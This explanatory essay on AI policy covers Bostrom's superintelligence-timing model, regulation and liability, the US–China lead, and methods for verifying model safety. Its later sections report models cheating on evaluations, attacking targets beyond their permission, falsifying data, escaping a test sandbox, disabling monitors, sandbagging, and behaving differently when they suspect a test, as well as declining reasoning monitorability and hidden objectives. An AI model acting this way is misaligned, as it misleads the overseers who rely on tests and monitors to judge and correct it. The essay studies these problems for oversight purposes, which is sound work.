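He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy after launching is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 as long as x is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

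A choice between now and never is unrealistic, because people could wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom therefore also works out how long they should wait. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. Expected lifespan is greatest with a delay of

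t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or with no delay if this comes out negative.

Suppose the risk today is 50 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, so that r is about 0.105. The best delay is then 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent. Another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, but during that year about two per cent of people would die who would have survived an immediate launch. Any further delay would, on average, lose more lives than it saves. An 18.6 per cent chance of killing everyone is still enormous, and it is acceptable in the model only because everyone would otherwise die of something else, on average within decades.

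*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes the following results, which give the best delay for different levels of initial risk.

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

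Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and research lowers it slowly but steadily. If research lowers the risk quickly, there is no need to wait long. If it lowers the risk very slowly, waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay.

These results depend heavily on several assumptions. For a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom shows that the best delay rises from zero to 29 years if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before. This discounting makes the centuries of extra life worth much less, but dying soon remains nearly as bad. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. Putting a life expectancy of 60 years into his formula instead of 1,400 raises the delay in the 9.4-year example to about 19.5 years.

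Medical progress without superintelligence would also change the result. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people alive today could still expect to be alive then. He does not estimate how likely such progress is.

The choice of whose interests to count probably matters most. A view that gives weight to future generations also counts all the lives that extinction would prevent, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that on such a view even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves that analysis out. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered.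 The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

In many scenarios in Bostrom's more detailed model, though, the best policy is to develop a system that is ready to launch quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes that safety research speeds up once such a system exists, because researchers can then study it and use it to help them.

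Bostrom's plan to move fast now and pause once a capable system is built gives opponents of early rules a reason to advance first, but it works only if someone is able to stop later. A developer that finishes its system with three rivals close behind may not be able to wait. The plan also depends on researchers learning a lot from the finished system. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe passes a test nine times out of ten and one with a 20 per cent chance passes eight times out of ten, so a few tests hardly distinguish them. If a capable system can also recognise a test and behave well during it, the pause will be worth less than Bostrom assumes.

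Delay also costs money. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so if AI raised growth by one percentage point, a year's delay would cost over $1 trillion in the first year alone. But firms could keep adopting existing models during a pause in training new ones. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes much longer than invention, firms still have years of gains to make from those models, and a short delay to the next model would cost less than this estimate.

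### Wrong targets and protected incumbents

The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur* quotes Ferguson's 2025 warning about heavy-handed regulators: "by the time they even figure out what's going on, it will have changed". In May 2025, he also urged foreign competition authorities not to confront AI with a "regulatory sledgehammer" (Vasant, 2025, *US FTC's Ferguson warns against 'knee-jerk regulatory' responses to AI*).

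Rules based on training compute are a good example of what he fears. Compute is the chips and processing that developers use to train and run models, and regulators like it because they can measure it. But developers have since found that a model often gives better answers if it spends longer on each question. A threshold that counts only training compute doesn't account for this improvement.

Governments can revise a threshold that targets the wrong companies or models. Until they do, the harm depends on what the rule requires. A misdirected reporting duty makes some companies file unnecessary reports, while a misdirected ban could stop useful work for years.

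Bostrom also raises some political risks. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. Badly designed rules can produce "safety theater", which slows useful applications while doing nothing about the real dangers. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, progress may be more sudden and dangerous once the pause ends. He does not estimate how likely these outcomes are, but the reaction to the 2023 pause letter makes a loss of credibility plausible.

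One complaint about regulation is that it can favour incumbents over challengers. For example, an audit that costs $5 million would add 0.5 per cent to a training budget of $1 billion, but 5 per cent to a budget of $100 million. The larger company might support the audit only because it puts the smaller one at a disadvantage.

In September 2026, after Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver to let rival developers hold certain conversations about safety, Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A moat is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he gave this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, similarly said that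 "a small group of commercially aligned companies" must not write the rules. Gomez competes with those companies, so he also has a commercial interest.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but a rule that a company requests out of self-interest can still prevent disasters. Legislators can exempt smaller developers, as the New York bill did with its $100 million threshold, although this doesn't help a challenger just above it. Ferguson objects most strongly to combining regulation with an antitrust exemption, but governments can adopt one without the other. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head, both thought existing law allowed companies to cooperate on safety.

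That cooperation may not include an agreed slowdown. Sharing news of a security flaw is different from agreeing when to release products, which is close to what a cartel does. But if governments set the pace by law, the companies do not need to agree on it. The moat objection is therefore stronger against a pace set by private agreement than against one set by statute, and people who fear a cartel have some reason to prefer the statute.

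Competition may also be healthier than the objection implies. In August 2026 Ferguson called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Lower entry costs make it harder for incumbents to keep rivals out, but they also make any fixed compliance cost a larger share of a newcomer's spending.

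### Existing law and liability

In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 under existing rules about court filings, without needing a new AI law. The case became a well-known warning to other lawyers.

Ferguson wants to handle AI in much the same way. In April 2026 he told lawmakers that the FTC would use its existing powers against deceptive claims about AI and against fraudsters who use it, but should not be an "all-purpose AI regulator" (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). According to Broadband Breakfast, the FTC under Ferguson no longer pursues AI applications simply because they have a "potentially illegal" use, and polices false claims instead.

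Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, agrees that existing law applies to AI but seems to consider it inadequate. Mondaq quotes her as saying that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". But after the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement in September 2026 to police themselves, she called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

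Existing law has gaps even for ordinary harms. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to win money for victims, which had been one of its main ways of doing so. *FTC oversight hearing* (2026), a summary of Senate testimony, describes a recent case about nonconsensual intimate images in which the agency obtained a court order but could not get millions of dollars in compensation. Both commissioners asked Congress to restore the power.

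Private lawsuits have other difficulties. In the earlier example, where a criminal group shuts down hospitals with a model's help, the hospitals would have to prove that the model made a real difference to the attack and that its developer had been careless. To judge carelessness, a court needs to know what a careful developer would have tested for, and perhaps nobody has worked that out yet. Even if the hospitals win, they cannot recover all their losses when the damage exceeds everything the developer owns.

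Supporters of liability have some answers. A legislature could make developers buy insurance, so that insurers would check developers' safety practices in advance. That would probably help, but compulsory insurance is itself a form of early regulation, because it applies before any harm. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested letting courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. A developer whose model caused $1 million of damage but narrowly missed causing $10 billion might then pay far more than $1 million. This could work if smaller accidents tend to come first and courts can tell which of them were near misses.

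### What a rival would do

In September 2026 President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press and CBS News. Many people who take the dangers of AI more seriously than he does also worry that China would overtake the United States if American development slowed.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese developers. The author estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely.

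Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average gap of about seven months, which is close to the smaller figure. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. The author would therefore add about two months to the American lead.

The larger figure is based on compute. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The author thinks they gain somewhat more than this from following closely, because they can also buy last year's training data cheaply, read about techniques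 that American companies have already proved, and steal secrets.

If Chinese companies gain that much from following American ones, the effect of a slowdown depends on whether it delays the release of models or their development. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January. If it holds the model back for safety tests until August instead of releasing it in February, Chinese companies have to wait six more months to train on its outputs, while the American company keeps building the next model. The true gap between the two countries may therefore stay the same or even widen.

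A limit on compute or on using AI to do AI research sets American companies back more, because it slows their own work. Chinese companies would have less to copy but would keep making progress on their own. The author expects such limits to use up a chunk of the American lead but not all of it, partly because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, each doubling gives about three months, so American companies that gave up half their compute would lose roughly three months. That is a lot compared with the actual lead of six or seven months, but much less than the loss of half their compute might suggest.

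The author acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce and that other estimates vary. Holding models back would also bring less benefit if companies stopped distillation by other means. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its countermeasures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Delaying a release is also a milder form of restraint that does nothing to slow the growth of capabilities inside the company. It therefore does not protect against the dangers of internal use or recursive self-improvement, which are the risks that worry many supporters of pacing most.

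These estimates make it doubtful that every form of American restraint would give China the lead, but they do not support an open-ended American pause. If American developers stopped altogether, Chinese developers could catch up in perhaps seven months, or somewhat longer as they ran out of American work to follow, and could then pull ahead.

### If the first failure could be catastrophic

Relying on existing law would fail almost completely if the first serious failure of an advanced AI system could kill a large part of humanity or leave people permanently unable to control the system. A court cannot compensate the dead, and the threat of bankruptcy does little more to deter a developer that already expects to lose everything in such a failure. Weil's proposal might still help, but only if cases about near misses reach the courts first.

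Learning from use would not work for the catastrophe itself, since nobody would be able to apply the lesson. Researchers could still learn from weaker systems if the same dangers appear in them at a smaller scale, but that might not happen. A system could behave well while it was too weak to gain anything by misbehaving, and years of good behaviour would then be poor evidence of how its more capable successors would behave.

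The argument that delay does harm still holds, because Bostrom's calculation already assumes that a failed launch kills everyone. But the question then becomes how long to wait, and when the risk is high the answer can be a decade or more, even on his person-affecting view, which counts only people alive today. People who also care about future generations would accept a longer wait.

High stakes don't fix a badly aimed rule, and they may make it more damaging if it leaves the public less willing to accept a better one. The complaint about incumbents also remains true, but higher prices and fewer competitors matter much less than a risk of extinction.

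A country gains nothing by being first to build an AI system that kills everyone, so its lead is valuable only if it would use the time to be more careful than its rival. It still has reason to fear that the rival will be careless, and so has reason to seek limits that bind both countries. By ChinaTalk's estimates, the United States could use some months of its lead to be more careful while it sought such limits, but probably not years.

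## What can be verified about an AI model's safety today

A developer that uses its lead to be careful has to spend that time finding out whether its model is safe. It can test what the model can do, watch how it behaves, read its written reasoning, examine its internal workings, try to prove something about it mathematically, or combine several kinds of evidence in one argument. Each method produces evidence, but usually for a narrower claim than the one a regulator wants to make.

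### Why "can" is easier to show than "cannot"

If a model breaks into a test network once, testers know that it can, but even a hundred failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. The testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little computing time, or it may have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Somebody else may also get it to succeed later by retraining it. Testers can deal with some of these possibilities by trying harder. They can also test the model on easier tasks, since a model that can't write a working ten-line program is very unlikely to invent a new kind of malware. But as models improve, they complete the easier tasks too, and testers can no longer use this argument.

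Testing can show that a model sometimes lies, but no number of honest answers can prove that it never will. A clean record still puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If a system fails in none of n independent trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so a thousand clean trials suggest a rate below 0.3 per cent.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. A car with exactly that rate would have a 37 per cent chance of such a record, so a cautious regulator might allow for a rate of up to three per million miles. The inference also depends on driving conditions staying the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once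 they get used to them.

That assumption is much harder to defend for a chatbot, because some users look for ways to make it fail. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that testers examined ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

### Capability evaluations

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks, along with tools and computing time, and count how many it completes. They use the result to estimate what the model can do on similar tasks.

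METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, involves a lot of work for one number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

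P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 per cent time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

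Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole, so the horizon may overstate how useful a model would be in an ordinary job. The horizon also provides no direct evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

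In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but the estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

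| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of roughly 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimates. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, by the lowest estimate, Sol was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. By the highest, Sol could complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

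Scoring matters this much because the test has few long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. Suppose a hypothetical model solves 12 of those 31 honestly, appears to solve another eight by cheating, and fails the other 11. Its success rate on long tasks is 39 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 65 per cent if it counts as success, and 52 per cent if the testers discard the eight. At 39 per cent, the curve falls below one half within the test's range of tasks, but at 65 per cent it doesn't, so the horizon becomes a guess about tasks longer than any the testers have.

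None of the three scoring methods is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes much of the evidence about long tasks, which is why the interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

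Suppose a law required developers to stop and add safeguards once a model's horizon passed 40 hours, a working week. By this result, Sol would have been under the limit if cheating counted as failure and over it otherwise. The law could fix the scoring in advance, and the obvious choice would be METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure. But then a model could get a lower score by cheating more, so its developer would have less reason to train it not to cheat.

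The regulator could instead have refused any figure until someone built better tasks. That would have been defensible, but skilled people would have had to spend weeks attempting the longer tasks, and the delay would have had little to do with how dangerous Sol was.

METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That judgement is plausible, but some of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was assessing, and METR could not use the trend to detect a model that departs from it.

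A regulator could have relied most on the finding that the model cheated, because METR observed it directly. The cheating is a good reason to require close monitoring of a model inside the company, whatever its time horizon. METR still warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, although METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions.

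In METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. That month METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Almost four months after that date, reviewers with unusually good access could not say for certain whether they had.

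### Behavioural tests

A model that could attack a hospital might never do so unless someone asked. To find out what a model tends to do, testers build a situation in which it could misbehave and count how often it does.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, describes a test the company designed after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The testers gave each model some extremely difficult hacking problems and planted another target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test involves only two planted services and does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

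The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra in a different simulation. The model again faced hard hacking problems, but this time internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI's test also looked at whether Astra attacks things it shouldn't while working on a difficult problem, and someone who had seen only that test would have expected a rate near zero. A rate of misbehaviour describes a model in a particular situation, and testers can try only some of the situations it will meet.

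AISI also tests whether models would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company. AISI later ran these tests on Astra and found no unprompted sabotage.

Many safety tests show a model a warning sign and then check whether it stops. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) examines whether models look for the warning in the first place. Among the four frontier models in the study, those that looked most often were not necessarily those that stopped most often after finding something. A model could therefore do well on the usual kind of test and still cause an accident because it never checked for warnings.

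In its June progress report, METR (2026) put little weight on such benchmarks when judging how models tend to behave. It gave more attention to real incidents, the incentives that training creates and the companies' own attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

### When a model suspects a test

Behavioural tests are useful only if the model would behave much the same outside them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published evidence that models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. OpenAI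 and Apollo therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

The problem was worse a year later. When Apollo tested Astra before release, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent at the highest setting. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo said that, given Astra's high awareness of being evaluated and the three days available for testing, the low rates were not substantial evidence in either direction about Astra's alignment (whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend).

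Astra wrote that it suspected it was being tested around half the time in Apollo's tests at the highest setting, but only 9.6 per cent of the time in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that produces a podcast on AI, told listeners that Astra could tell it was being tested "around half the time", which is accurate only for the Apollo tests. The true rates may be higher, because both figures count only suspicions that the model wrote down. These suspicions can also be wrong, since models voiced them 0.76 per cent of the time in the real coding sessions on which OpenAI built its simulation.

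The effect of suspicion on behaviour is also less clear than the 2025 result might suggest. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found signs that the model suspected a test in 19 per cent of hazardous tasks where it responded once and 6 per cent of those where it kept acting on camera images. One open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of those in which it didn't. This is only a correlation, and the study found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one case the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test, guessed that the testers wanted it to carry out a hazardous instruction, and did so.

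One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation unchanged, and had Sol and Astra each produce the next turn with simulated tools. Another model then tried to tell the real session from Astra's simulated one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags than Sol.

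This is probably the best evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in everyday coding, but it is weaker evidence that Astra is safe. Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600, so a company running a million tasks a day could expect about 600 flags a day. The method also can't cover situations that haven't yet come up in anyone's work, which include most of the catastrophes people worry about.

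METR had anticipated part of this difficulty. Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to evade detection. Astra did misbehave much less, which could mean that OpenAI's training worked, that the model hides more of its misbehaviour, or both.

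A good test result is weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model could easily produce it too. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe model passes a test 99 per cent of the time. If an unsafe model would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass should raise the regulator's confidence that the model is safe from 50 to 91 per cent. If an unsafe model would recognise the test and pass 90 per cent of the time, confidence should rise only to 52 per cent.

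### Reading a model's written reasoning

Most frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read these steps for warning signs, such as a plan to hide a mistake. This can help distinguish an honest failure from a deliberate one, since the two may look identical in the model's output.

Checking a model by reading its written reasoning fails if that reasoning omits what influenced the answer. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* found that models' stated reasons did not reliably reveal which factors governed their decisions. Gizmodo reports that in mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

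OpenAI measures what it calls monitorability by having one model, the monitor, answer questions about what another model did. For example, testers might add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the hint changed the other model's answer. OpenAI's score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears. Multiplying the two shares would give 0.72 for a monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent, and zero for one that flags everything.

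On these tests, monitors that could read only Astra's reasoning did worse than they had with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions also generally did worse, though those that saw only actions did better. The declines occurred mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out evidence the monitors needed. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote at length. It remained in a few tests, including one where a hint had shifted Astra's answers but its reasoning contained a different, independent-sounding explanation.

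Astra can also control its written reasoning much better than earlier models. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among passages of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Obeying is harmless here, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to do so for other purposes, so the reasoning that the monitor reads is less trustworthy.

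OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged on the day of release that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". It stressed that the findings about evading monitors came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, and that Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also said it had seen no evidence that Astra could hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. These points don't fully explain the decline, because monitorability also fell in tests where nobody asked the model to hide anything.

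If later models decline in the same way, OpenAI expects soon to have much less confidence that its current monitoring can detect many forms of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept further decline past a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but in September it didn't say what the limit was.

Some design choices may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra. This design passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, which may let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the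 architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, but both could be right, since Kokotajlo's concern is about what competitors do next.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the calculations that produce a model's words. This work, called interpretability, usually involves searching the model's internal numbers for patterns that correspond to concepts. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a pattern in one of their models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model started bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence about what the pattern does, because the researchers changed it and saw the effect they expected.

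Interpretability can also help researchers study how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic weakened internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are associated with recognising tests, and the model misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. This experiment doesn't depend on the model writing that it suspects a test, so it is a useful complement to counting such statements.

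In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams, which had access to the model's internals and training data, succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary user would, and failed. The result is encouraging for inspectors with good access, but the teams knew there was something to find. An inspector who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether the model has no hidden objective or the search missed one.

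Researchers can show that a particular pattern exists inside a model and affects its behaviour. Showing that no dangerous pattern exists is harder, as it is with capabilities, because it would require a nearly complete account of how the model works, and nobody has one for a frontier model. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives to monitoring written reasoning, including monitoring the model's internal activity.

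### Formal proof

In May 2024, Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed avoiding the limits of testing by building "guaranteed safe" AI. They argued that testers can always miss a serious flaw, and that someone could build a secret trigger into a model that is cryptographically hard to detect. They compared AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but deeper engineering theory later reduced failures to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

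The proposal has three parts:

1. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
2. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
3. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a warehouse robot, the specification might be that the chance of its arm hitting a person must stay below one in ten million per hour. The world model would describe how the arm moves, how often the sensors fail and how people walk around the warehouse. The verifier would show that the robot's control program keeps the risk below the limit in every situation the world model allows. The guarantee can be a full proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation.

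A proof that a warehouse robot is safe can contain no mistakes and still fail to protect people if the world model behind it is wrong. If the world model assumes that people always walk upright, the robot may still hit a worker who crawls under a shelf to pick up a dropped phone. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include every future effect relevant to safety and to err on the side of caution where possible. That is a realistic aim in a warehouse, but for a general-purpose AI model that writes to millions of people, the world model would have to predict how those people respond, including the ones trying to misuse it.

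The specification is just as hard. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to define formally, although theoretical proposals exist. They suggest using several specifications at once, which may reduce the risk of relying on one bad definition but doesn't help if all the definitions leave out the same thing. The usual objection to guaranteed safe AI is therefore that it moves the difficulty from testing the system to describing the world and what people want.

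Since then the clearest progress has been on the verifier. In July 2025 Harmonic announced that its AI system had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in a language that lets a computer check every step. Better automatic provers make it easier to verify a precisely stated claim, but they don't identify what must be proved to show that a general-purpose model is safe. OpenAI based its case for releasing Astra in September 2026 on training, tests and monitoring.

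For now, formal proof may be more useful for the software around a model than for the model itself. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that the code of seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification. A similar proof for the software that confines a model during testing would be valuable, because OpenAI's agents got out of a confined test environment. The proof would still depend on the hardware working as expected and on nobody leaving a connection open by mistake.

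### Safety cases

Since no single method is enough, developers increasingly combine them. One way to do this is a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The author states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and provides evidence for each. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and OpenAI has called for them before training runs.

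Return to the invented model that criminals used to shut down hospitals. Before selling access to it, the developer might have claimed that for the next year the model would not enable people without expert skills to do this. The supporting claims could be:

1. The developer has identified every realistic way in which the model could help with such an attack.
2. The model can't perform the hardest steps, even when skilled testers try to make it do so.
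3. If it can perform them, its safeguards block the people who ask.
4. If the safeguards fail, monitoring catches the misuse before anyone shuts down a hospital.

If the second claim is true, the developer doesn't need the third and fourth. Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for this kind of inability argument about hacking in 2024. It is the simplest kind of safety case, but it is becoming unavailable for the strongest models. OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A safety case for Astra therefore has to rely on its safeguards and on how the model behaves.

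Safeguards can look stronger in combination than they are. If blocking lets through one dangerous request in 100 and monitoring misses one in 100 of those, only one in 10,000 gets past both. But this assumes the two fail independently, and if the same disguise fools both, one in 100 still gets through. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference. The whole safety argument has a similar problem, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would undermine several of the supporting claims at once.

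The main advantage of a safety case is that it exposes such assumptions to criticism. An outsider can answer the first claim above by naming a form of attack that the developer forgot. But nobody has settled how to write a good safety case for AI. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which proposes a version for the US Department of Defense, says this version needs more detail before people can apply it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier models.

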